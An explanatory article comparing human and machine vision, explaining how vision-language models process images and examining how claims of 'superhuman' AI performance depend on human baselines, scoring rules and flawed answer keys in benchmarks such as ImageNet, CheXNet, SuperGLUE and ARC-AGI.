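# Comparing Human and Machine Perception and Image-Making, and What "Superhuman" Means

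## Human and machine perception and image-making in outline

Perception is getting information about the world from light, sound and other signals. People perceive with eyes, ears and a brain. Computer programs now do comparable work on image files and recordings. They name the objects in a photograph, transcribe speech and answer questions about a chart, and some produce pictures from a written description. On several tests, these programs score as well as people or better. Researchers, companies and journalists then describe them as "human-level" or "superhuman". Here, "superhuman" means that a system does better than humans at a stated task.

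People and programs differ a good deal in the input they receive and how they give their answers, and these differences affect how much a comparison between them can show.

### What people see and how they make images

The human eye responds to a narrow band of electromagnetic radiation, with wavelengths from about 380 to 750 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which excludes infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. In daylight, colour vision depends on three types of cone cell, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina at the back of the eye. Their sensitivities peak at about 420, 534 and 564 nanometres, and their ranges overlap. The brain therefore receives only three signals, however complicated the mixture of wavelengths, and two physically different mixtures look the same if each type of cone responds equally to both.

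An ordinary digital photograph imitates this arrangement. It stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, so a program that works from photographs starts with roughly the colour information that a person would get. If the program does better than people on such pictures, something other than extra colour information explains it.

People see sharply in only a small part of a scene. Cones are densest in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) puts the fovea's extent at a few degrees of visual angle, which is about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, according to a rule of thumb in *Perception and Action in Sports*. Cone density falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees, and people's ability to see fine detail and distinguish colours also declines.

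People make up for this by moving their eyes. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review, reports about three fast jumps (saccades) a second, each lasting some 20 to 50 milliseconds, with pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. *Rapid visual adaptation persists across saccades* reports two to four jumps a second. People take in nearly all useful information during the pauses, because the visual system largely suppresses processing while the eye is moving.

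Beatson and colleagues review decades of evidence that the brain does not stitch these pauses into one complete, sharp picture. Someone making a peanut butter sandwich looks almost only at the jar, the knife, the bread and their own hands. In experiments on "change blindness", researchers deleted or rotated an object in a scene while the viewer's eyes were moving, and viewers often missed the change even though they knew to watch for one. The brain seems to keep a compressed record of three or four objects from one pause to the next. Researchers still disagree about why the whole scene nevertheless looks detailed. People may overestimate what they see at the edges, or the brain may fill in the edges from the centre and from past experience, or both.

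Viewing time therefore affects what a person can do. Someone who sees a picture for a fifth of a second gets information from a single pause of the eyes, while someone with a minute can make about 180 eye movements.

People find it harder to produce an image than to perceive one. The body has no organ that displays pictures, so people have to convey them through movement. They can draw, paint or model by hand, use tools such as cameras and drawing software to do part of the work, or describe a scene to someone else, who then has to imagine or draw it. These methods are mostly slow, and each loses some information. Most people can recognise a friend's face at once but cannot draw it, so a bad drawing is poor evidence of what its maker saw. Any vision test has a milder form of this problem, since people always answer through a word, a key press or a click.

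### How a vision-language model processes a picture

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Suppose someone gives the model a square photograph of a red cup beside a blue plate, 1,024 pixels on each side, and asks what colour the cup is. The computer represents the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, or a little over three million in all.

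The program first cuts the grid into square patches. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches, for this photograph. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and a count of 1,296 patches for a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image. Neither company has published the full workings of its current models, so the steps below follow the standard design in the open literature.

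Each patch now becomes a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, sets out the usual recipe. The program writes the pixel values of patch $j$ as one long column, $\mathrm{vec}(I_j)$, which has 3,072 entries for a 32-pixel patch in three colours, and computes

$$v_j = W\,\mathrm{vec}(I_j) + b.$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. Both are set during training and are the same for every patch. The program then adds to each vector numbers that encode the patch's position in the grid, because the vectors alone don't indicate where each patch was.

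At this stage the vector for a patch in the middle of the cup holds information about a small area of red and nothing about cups. A calculation called attention brings in the surroundings. From every vector the program computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to take an average of the values. That average then updates the patch's vector. Leaving out one term, the formula in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) is

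$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query or key, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into weights. (The missing term matters inside the language model, where it stops each position from drawing on later ones.) After many rounds of this, the vector for a patch of red can also reflect the handle next to it and the table underneath.

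The vectors then enter a language model, which developers have usually already trained on text. A small network, the projector, converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a model in which the converted patches and the question form a single sequence, and the language model processes the patches exactly as it does words. Attention runs across the whole sequence, so the vectors for "colour" and "cup" in the question can use information from the patches that show the cup. Other designs keep the image vectors out of the text sequence and give the language model separate attention layers for them.

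The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Vo gives the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor for each token. For a question $q$ about an image with vectors $\mathbf{v}$, and an answer made of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

$$P(a \mid q, \mathbf{v}) \times P(b \mid q, \mathbf{v}, a) \times P(c \mid q, \mathbf{v}, a, b).$$

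The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. The program selects one, here "red", appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The grid gives every part of the picture the same resolution, so it has no equivalent of the fovea. The total number of patches limits the detail. At its "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 2,500 patches, so the software shrinks a 2,048-pixel square to 1,600 pixels on each side before the model processes it, and small print may become illegible. The most detailed setting allows 30,000 patches. Smaller patches would preserve more detail but require more computation, because halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of pairs that attention compares by sixteen.

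A language model can often guess the answer from the question alone. It will probably answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana, with or without a picture. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* therefore pairs each test with a "blind" control, in which the same model gets the same question without the image. The difference between the two scores measures how much the image contributed.

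Image generators turn a text description into pixels. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Image generators are often separate from the models that interpret images. For example, GPT-6 Astra sends image requests to one of OpenAI's GPT Image models, and Claude models accept images as input but do not generate them.

### Benchmarks, accuracy and top-5 error

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different groups can compare their systems on the same items. The answers that count as correct are called the ground truth, and people have often supplied them. Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong.

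The best-known benchmark in computer vision is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. Programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to water bottles. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that each photograph has only one label because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. But a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, in which case "apple" is hardly a mistake. The organisers therefore let programs give five answers per photograph and counted the photograph as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five answers matches. Top-1 error is the share for which the program's most confident answer doesn't match.

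Suppose a program gives five ranked answers for each of ten photographs. Its first answer matches the correct label on seven of them. On two more, the correct label is among its second to fifth answers, and on the last, it is not among the five. Top-1 accuracy is then 7 out of 10, or 70%. Top-5 accuracy is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and top-5 error is 10%.

The same program can be 70% or 90% accurate depending on the scoring rule, and people who quote scores do not always give the rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, puts the best ImageNet accuracy in 2021 at 91%. That figure is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the program's first guess. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2017 winning entry an error of 2.25%, or 97.75% accuracy, but that figure is top-5, which counts an answer as correct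 if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. The 2021 figure is lower because top-1 is a stricter rule, not because programs became less accurate.

### When machines were said to pass people

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in a six-game match. In the ImageNet image-classification competition, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when large neural networks entered, and to 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for a human labeller. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with first beating people, but its 3.57% error came later that year. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported that their system transcribed recorded telephone conversations with about as few errors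 as professional transcribers. According to Stanford HAI, by 2023 the best model had reached 84.3% on a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, compared with about 80% for people.

These results are less alike than most accounts suggest, because the human baselines differed. Kasparov was the best player in the world, the human ImageNet score came from one trained labeller, and the transcribers were competent professionals. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also included a caveat, which later accounts tend to omit, that a better score on ImageNet does not show that machine vision beats human vision at general object recognition.

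Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, lists vision among the improvements over earlier versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026) reports that the model came out on 17 November. Models of this kind remain uneven. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but OpenAI's guide to its vision models still includes identifying a chess position from a picture among the tasks they struggle with.

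Three questions remain. Which abilities do machines have that people lack? Are comparisons between the two valid, given how differently they take in a picture and give an answer? And how does calling one such ability superhuman affect the argument about artificial general intelligence (AI with broad ability across cognitive tasks)?

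## What "superhuman" can mean

Writers have called both Deep Blue's chess and the 2015 ImageNet results superhuman, although the human baselines were very different. The word has no agreed threshold, so a system that one writer calls superhuman may be only competent by another's standard.

### Better than whom, and by how much

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a detailed scale that ranks an AI system by the share of people it outperforms. Above the lowest grade, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The scale also separates narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

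| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; PaLI, which answers questions about images | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
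| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess program Stockfish | None |

The ratings date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. The last column therefore describes the chatbots of that year.

The Expert grade for image generators seems inconsistent with the scale's own rule, which would require DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, to beat nine in ten of the people who draw well. Morris and colleagues justified the grade by saying that DALL-E 2 makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, so a program could beat nearly all of them and still lose to an ordinary professional illustrator. Morris and colleagues withheld the next grade up because the program drew hands with the wrong number of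 fingers and produced illegible lettering. They also thought that in practice it might be only Competent, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, sets a much lower bar. In *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he defines the word as "better than most humans, or even most experts". If beating most humans is enough, DALL-E 2 was superhuman at drawing, and GPT-4 was superhuman at helping people rethink a difficult emotional situation, which Mollick reports it did better than 85% of humans. On the Google DeepMind scale, GPT-4's result would rate as Competent at most, and only if the people it beat had some skill at the task.

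Mollick also divides progress towards AGI into four tiers:

- **Co-intelligence:** people working with AI often do better than either alone.
- **Artificial focused intelligence:** a system beats the average expert at one well-defined and intellectually demanding task, though the best people still beat the system.
- **Weak AGI:** a system beats the average expert at every task in some jobs.
- **AGI:** a machine does any task better than a human.

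In 2024 Mollick thought AI had probably reached the second of these tiers in parts of medicine, law and writing, and that no system had reached the third. A system can therefore be superhuman in his sense while the best people in the field still outperform it.

Other writers reserve "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans. Today's chess engines easily meet that standard, but Deep Blue would not, because it won its match against Kasparov by only one point.

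### Doing a task better, and doing what nobody can do

Morris and colleagues point out that their top grade also covers tasks people cannot do at all, because a system that can do one outperforms everyone by definition. Their examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

"Superhuman" can mean that a system does a human task better than people do, or that it does a task nobody can do. A researcher can test the first claim by giving people and the system the same items and comparing their scores. If nobody can do the task, the human score is zero or at chance level, so beating it means little. The researcher instead has to check the system's answers against something other than human judgement, such as a measuring instrument or a later event.

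Doing what no person can do is also poor evidence of intelligence on its own. An infrared camera detects wavelengths that people can't see. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, "No AI". A program must first count as AI to reach their top grade, and its performance doesn't determine whether it does.

Which of the two claims fits AlphaFold depends on what it is compared with. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this. However, scientists have mostly established these shapes by laboratory experiment, and nobody can work one out by reading the sequence. AlphaFold therefore does something that unaided people cannot. When it is compared with laboratory work, the interesting questions are how often its predictions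 agree with experiment and how much time and money they save.

### Strength and effort

For tasks that people can do, it helps to separate a system's strength from its effort. Strength is the level of human performance the system beats, from the average person's to that of the best living specialist. Effort is the resources it uses to do so, and a strong program can use far more of them than a weak one.

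OpenAI's o3 model became the standard example in December 2024, when it took the ARC-AGI test. Each visual puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles when it generated six samples for each. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it solved 87.5%, more than the average crowdworker.

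o3's longer run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle. The cost was first reported as about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since changed the prices behind its estimate twice and now lists $4,560. It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so o3 beat the average person at about 900 times the cost.

That gap has since reversed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the test up to February 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88 a puzzle. Among results with a published cost, the closest to o3's score comes from a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 88.0% for $0.67 a puzzle on its low setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. This is about one 6,800th of the cost now listed for o3, and less than a seventh of what ARC Prize paid people. By November 2026 the best models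 had reached 98.5%, and ARC Prize's *Results* show Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, with exactly o3's old score.

Money is only a rough measure of effort. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the early fall in cost to models running fewer attempts in parallel, and a price also reflects what a company chooses to charge. Human effort is just as hard to price. ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the test, consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calculates that it paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It then prices only the energy that a player's brain uses, as if it were electricity, and gets 0.067 cents. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so whether a machine is cheaper than a person can depend on which one is used.

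### A claim with five blanks

A complete claim to superhuman performance fills in five blanks:

> On **[task]**, the system does better than **[reference group]**, judged by **[measure]**, under **[conditions]**, within **[budget]**.

A program for reading chest X-rays shows how much a claim of superhuman performance depends on how each blank is filled. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia and compared it with four radiologists at Stanford University, who had between 4 and 28 years of experience. The program is old and its scores don't show what current systems can do, but the test is small enough to examine piece by piece. With the blanks filled in, the claim is that CheXNet did better than the average of four radiologists at deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, judged by F1 score on 420 front-view images with no patient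 history, at an unstated cost.

The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision ($P$) is the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the actual pneumonia cases that the reader finds. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A reader with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5 gets an F1 score of about 0.44. CheXNet scored 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.442, 0.383, 0.365 and 0.356, and averaged 0.387.

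**Reference group.** CheXNet beat the average radiologist in the study and three of the four individually, but the fourth scored slightly higher. It would have beaten the general public easily, since hardly anyone outside medicine can read a chest X-ray. On the Google DeepMind scale, beating three skilled people out of four makes a system Competent, and a sample of four is too small to establish the 90th percentile that an Expert grade requires. Even the individual ranking is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for CheXNet's score (0.387 to 0.481) overlaps with every radiologist's interval. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the gap between the program and the radiologists' average, which was 0.051, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.084 that only just excludes zero.

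The choice of human comparison group also matters outside medicine. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers. One Useful Thing describes a re-analysis that put the model in the 69th percentile of everyone who takes the exam and the 48th percentile of those who pass it. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzle test, the average person scores 60% and a panel of experts solves every puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, far above the average person and a little below the panel.

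ARC-AGI-3 scores performance against a human baseline, but that baseline does not represent the average person. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Calculating an F1 score requires a set of correct answers, but the CheXNet study had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against each of the other four, treating the other reader's labels as correct, and averaged the results. CheXNet was one of the five readers, so each radiologist's score depended partly on agreeing with the program. The scores therefore measured agreement between readers, and a radiologist who alone spotted a real case of pneumonia would have lost marks for it.

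The published averages imply that radiologists agreed with CheXNet more than with one another, with average F1 scores of 0.435 and about 0.37 respectively. The second figure can be calculated from those averages because the F1 score for two readers is the same whichever of them supplies the "correct" labels. CheXNet was trained on nearly 100,000 X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, and it may have learned something close to the profession's common opinion. That would be useful in a clinic, but closer agreement with radiologists does not necessarily mean that the program is right more often.

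Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the radiologists nor CheXNet had a side view of the chest or the patient's history. They say a side view is necessary for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses. A radiologist who knows that the patient has had a fever and a cough can interpret a vague shadow as pneumonia with more confidence. Having this information might have changed the result, and CheXNet could not have used a written history because it takes only a single image as input.

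A machine's score can also depend heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long sessions. In the second setup, at its maximum effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

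Whether a system counts as superhuman can also depend on its opponents. *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, a forum discussion, describes a stage in which a system, such as the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, beats top players in normal play but loses once people find tactics aimed at its weaknesses. One reply explains why a win rate can mislead. If a system wins 95% of its games, the remaining 5% may be harmless bad luck, or it may come from situations that an opponent can bring about on purpose. This matters less for CheXNet than for a program that screens images for forgeries, because people don't usually alter X-rays to fool the program reading them.

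Rajpurkar and colleagues report neither what the program cost to run nor how long the radiologists took. These figures would matter most where money or staff are short. The paper cites an estimate that two-thirds of the world's population lacks access to radiology diagnostics. A clinic with no radiologist realistically has no alternative to the program, so a system could be worth having there even if it performed worse than all four Stanford radiologists.

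**Task.** The comparison covers one yes-or-no question about one disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues extended the program to 14 conditions and reported better results than earlier programs on all of them. The four radiologists had also labelled all 14 conditions on the test images, but the paper compares them with the program only on pneumonia. A radiologist's job is wider still and includes noticing things that nobody asked about.

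People leave out most of these details when they repeat the result. The paper's own abstract describes an algorithm that works "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", although it later mentions the average and the F1 score. *Context Learning for Bone Shadow Exclusion in CheXNet Accuracy Improvement* (2020) lists the four radiologists' years of experience, then reports that CheXNet's performance is statistically higher than radiologists'. Its summary omits the F1 score, the lack of patient histories and the radiologist who did better than the program.

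## How the human side of a comparison is measured

A human baseline comes from an experiment, and the people who run it choose whom to recruit, how much training and pay to offer, which test items to use, how to combine the answers and what to count as correct. Any of these choices can move the human score by several percentage points, which is often more than the margin by which a system beats it.

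Papers seldom describe these choices. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how well people answer questions about images, includes an audit of the reports behind 101 vision benchmarks. Only 49 of the reports give a human baseline, and of those, one states a time limit for the participants and one gives their screen resolution. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

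### The ImageNet score of 5.1%

The 5.1% top-5 error that became "human performance" on ImageNet is one person's error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues found that untrained people did badly at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, mostly because they didn't know that the right category existed. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. For each photograph, the annotators chose five categories from a full list that showed 13 example pictures of each.

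The annotator behind the 5.1% figure practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, though photographs of some dog breeds took several minutes. The other annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category.

Machines would have passed the human benchmark in 2013, when the winning program's error was 11.7%, if the less practised annotator had set it. Measured against the other annotator, whose error was 5.1%, they passed it in 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported 4.94%. That difference of 0.16 points amounts to two or three photographs in 1,500. The chance selection of photographs could shift the annotator's score by much more, since the usual 95% margin of error for a score of 5.1% on a sample of this size is about 1.1 points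 either way. The 2015 result is therefore good evidence that a program had drawn level with one well-practised person, but weak evidence that it had overtaken that person.

### Retesting people on ImageNet

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with five of the paper's own authors, who trained far more thoroughly than in the earlier comparison. They practised on 3,000 photographs, did extra exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a guide to telling 431 of the categories apart. While labelling, they could also look at 100 example pictures per category. The median time per person to label the 2,000 test photographs was 36 hours.

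They also changed the scoring. Top-5 scoring is sometimes too generous, because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle and a program that recognizes a turtle can list all five. Top-1 scoring is too strict for photographs that show several things. Under multi-label scoring, each photograph has a set of acceptable labels, and the single answer given must be one of them. To build those sets, three of the authors reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 photographs.

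On the original ImageNet photographs, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. That model would have seemed superhuman in a study that tested only the weakest of the five, and worse than human in one that tested only the strongest. All five people beat the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points, which contradicts the first claims of superhuman accuracy.

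Half of the test photographs came from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that four of the paper's authors had already built by closely following the method used for the original ImageNet. On these photographs, the people's scores changed by less than one percentage point, while the best model's fell to 89.6%, below all five people's scores. What the photographs showed also mattered. On the original photographs in the 590 categories of inanimate objects, even the weakest person scored 97.0%, against the model's 95.0%. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

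One weakness of the study is that the three authors who built the answer key had seen the test photographs. They avoided the data for six months so that their memory of it would fade. The two participants who had never seen the photographs scored 95.7% and 97.3%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

By 2022 the models had improved, and faults in the answer key were distorting their scores. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review all 676 of one large model's answers that the key marked wrong. The panel judged that in 298 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car a taxi and the key had not. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

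With the corrected key, the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Vasudevan and colleagues then rescored the best labeller from 2020 on the 1,000 photographs that person had labelled. The labeller scored 97.4%, and two models scored 97.8% and 98.6%. The labeller was still slightly ahead on objects, at 99.0% against 98.8% for the better model. Machines thus passed the best of five trained people on this test about seven years after the first announcement. A person who knew the categories would still find about 40% of the first model's remaining mistakes obviously wrong.

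### Recruitment, pay and the choice of items

Tests of language show the same problems, and the details are easier to compare because one benchmark contains several human baselines. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks on which the best programs of the time beat the human score six times. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

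The programs answered every question in the test, but on most tasks the people answered a small sample. For six of the ten tasks, the sample was 100 questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that was 3% of the test. The people scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best of the leading programs scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a different sample could have reversed the ranking.

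Recruiters also filtered workers by their practice scores. On those same six tasks, only people who scored at or above the median could take the real test. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, people needed at least 65%. It is reasonable to keep out people who click at random, but these filters also change the reference group, so the "human" score on the six tasks is that of the better half of the crowdworkers who applied.

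Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the six tasks with 100 questions. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the human scores, and they point to the large gap between people and programs on the $3.60 task. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in much more than pay, and nobody gave the same questions to people at two different rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

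Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one question about forces, the key listed "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. In another, the passage described shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A person who reads carefully loses a mark on such items, while a program can gain one if its training questions contain similar mistakes.

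Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding in 2023. They also admit that, without a comparison under proper conditions, nobody could claim that people were still better either. Their criticism applies to programs that later models have long since overtaken.

### Combining several people's answers

Once several people have answered the same question, researchers have to turn their answers into one. Many take a majority vote. Imagine five people who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of one another. The vote is right whenever at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

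$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5 = 0.205+0.410+0.328 \approx 0.94.$$

Nobody in the group scores above 80%, yet the published baseline would be 94%. A program that scored 90% would beat every member of the group but score below the majority vote. Voting also lowers bad scores. If each person is right 40% of the time, perhaps because the questions contain a trap, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

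The gain depends on independence. If all five people make exactly the same mistakes, the vote scores 80% and adds nothing. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Of the 204 ImageNet photographs that both of Russakovsky and colleagues' annotators labelled, one annotator got 11 wrong and the other 24. Independent errors would have coincided on about one photograph, but the two were both wrong on five. (On two of the five, the official label was itself a mistake.)

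Another way to combine answers is to count a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Under this rule, the imaginary five reach 99.97%. For the two ImageNet annotators, it cuts the error on the shared photographs to 2.4%, about half the 4.9% of the program they were compared with. The rule measures what a group could achieve if it always knew which member to trust. No actual group can do this, so the result is an upper limit on human performance and a poor measure of a typical person's performance.

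SuperGLUE mixed these methods. The human score of 80.0% on a task about word meanings is an average of individual scores, while the human scores on most of the other tasks are for answers chosen by vote. The leaderboard listed both kinds of score side by side in a row labelled "human baselines".

### Scoring against an answer key with mistakes in it

If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, an observer who makes no mistakes scores 95%. For yes-or-no questions, someone with a true accuracy of $a$ on a test where a share $e$ of the labels is wrong should expect a score of

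$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e,$$

provided that the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key. The second term covers the lucky cases in which the two coincide. With $e=0.05$, a person who is truly right 90% of the time scores 86%.

A program trained on data with the same flaws may not meet that condition. If it reproduces half of the wrong labels and is right about everything else, it gets 97.5%, which is higher than the perfect observer's score.

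This happens in practice with ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers normally use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They then scored ten models on the remaining photographs, using both the old and the new labels.

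EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% with the old answer key and 91.4% with the new one. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. The gap shrank from 19 points to 14 although neither model had changed. The published figures imply that the old key marked EVA-02 correct on more than 1,300 photographs with wrong labels, because its correct answers on the other photographs are too few to account for its total. A person taking the same test could learn those errors only by studying the training pictures as the ImageNet annotators did.

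The new key also has limits. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label on 33.3% of the photographs, while in earlier projects the figure was between 11.0% and 21.6%. The difference is largely due to how hard the annotators looked. At first they tried to label every object they could find, but they stopped when this led them to tiny socks and car wheels that they could identify only from the context.

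### The ARC-AGI-2 panel and the FrontierMath teams

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the coloured-grid puzzle test, has a much larger human study behind it, and ARC Prize lists a "human panel" at 100%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, recruited 407 people from many occupations, seated them at computers in a conference room, and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They describe the testers as non-experts from the general public, although the survey by Vahdati and colleagues describes the panel as experts. Neither occupation nor experience with mathematics or programming clearly predicted how well people did.

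No panel sat down and solved every puzzle. The 100% follows from the way Chollet and colleagues chose the puzzles, because they kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. A puzzle can pass this filter and still defeat most people. If only one person in nine can solve it and nine people try, the chance that two or more succeed is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9-9\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8\approx 0.26.$$

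About a quarter of such puzzles would therefore get into the test, and the panel would have a perfect score on them.

The same study supports several lower figures for human performance. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, adds an estimate for the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to rank commercial models.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles in the final test that at least two people solved, at least in part |
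| 75% | Successful attempts in the final set, aggregated by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts in the final set, counted by test grid |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all test grids, including those in puzzles that the designers later dropped |
| 60% | The average person, according to ARC Prize's website |
| 53% or lower | The average person on the 120 ranking puzzles, as estimated in the forum post |

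The last figure comes from dividing the average number of people who solved each ranking puzzle, about 4.8, by the nine or ten who usually tried. It is rough, since Chollet and colleagues report that as few as two people attempted some puzzles. According to the post, the pay also gave people a reason to give up early. In 90 minutes at $5 a puzzle, they could earn the most by skipping anything difficult.

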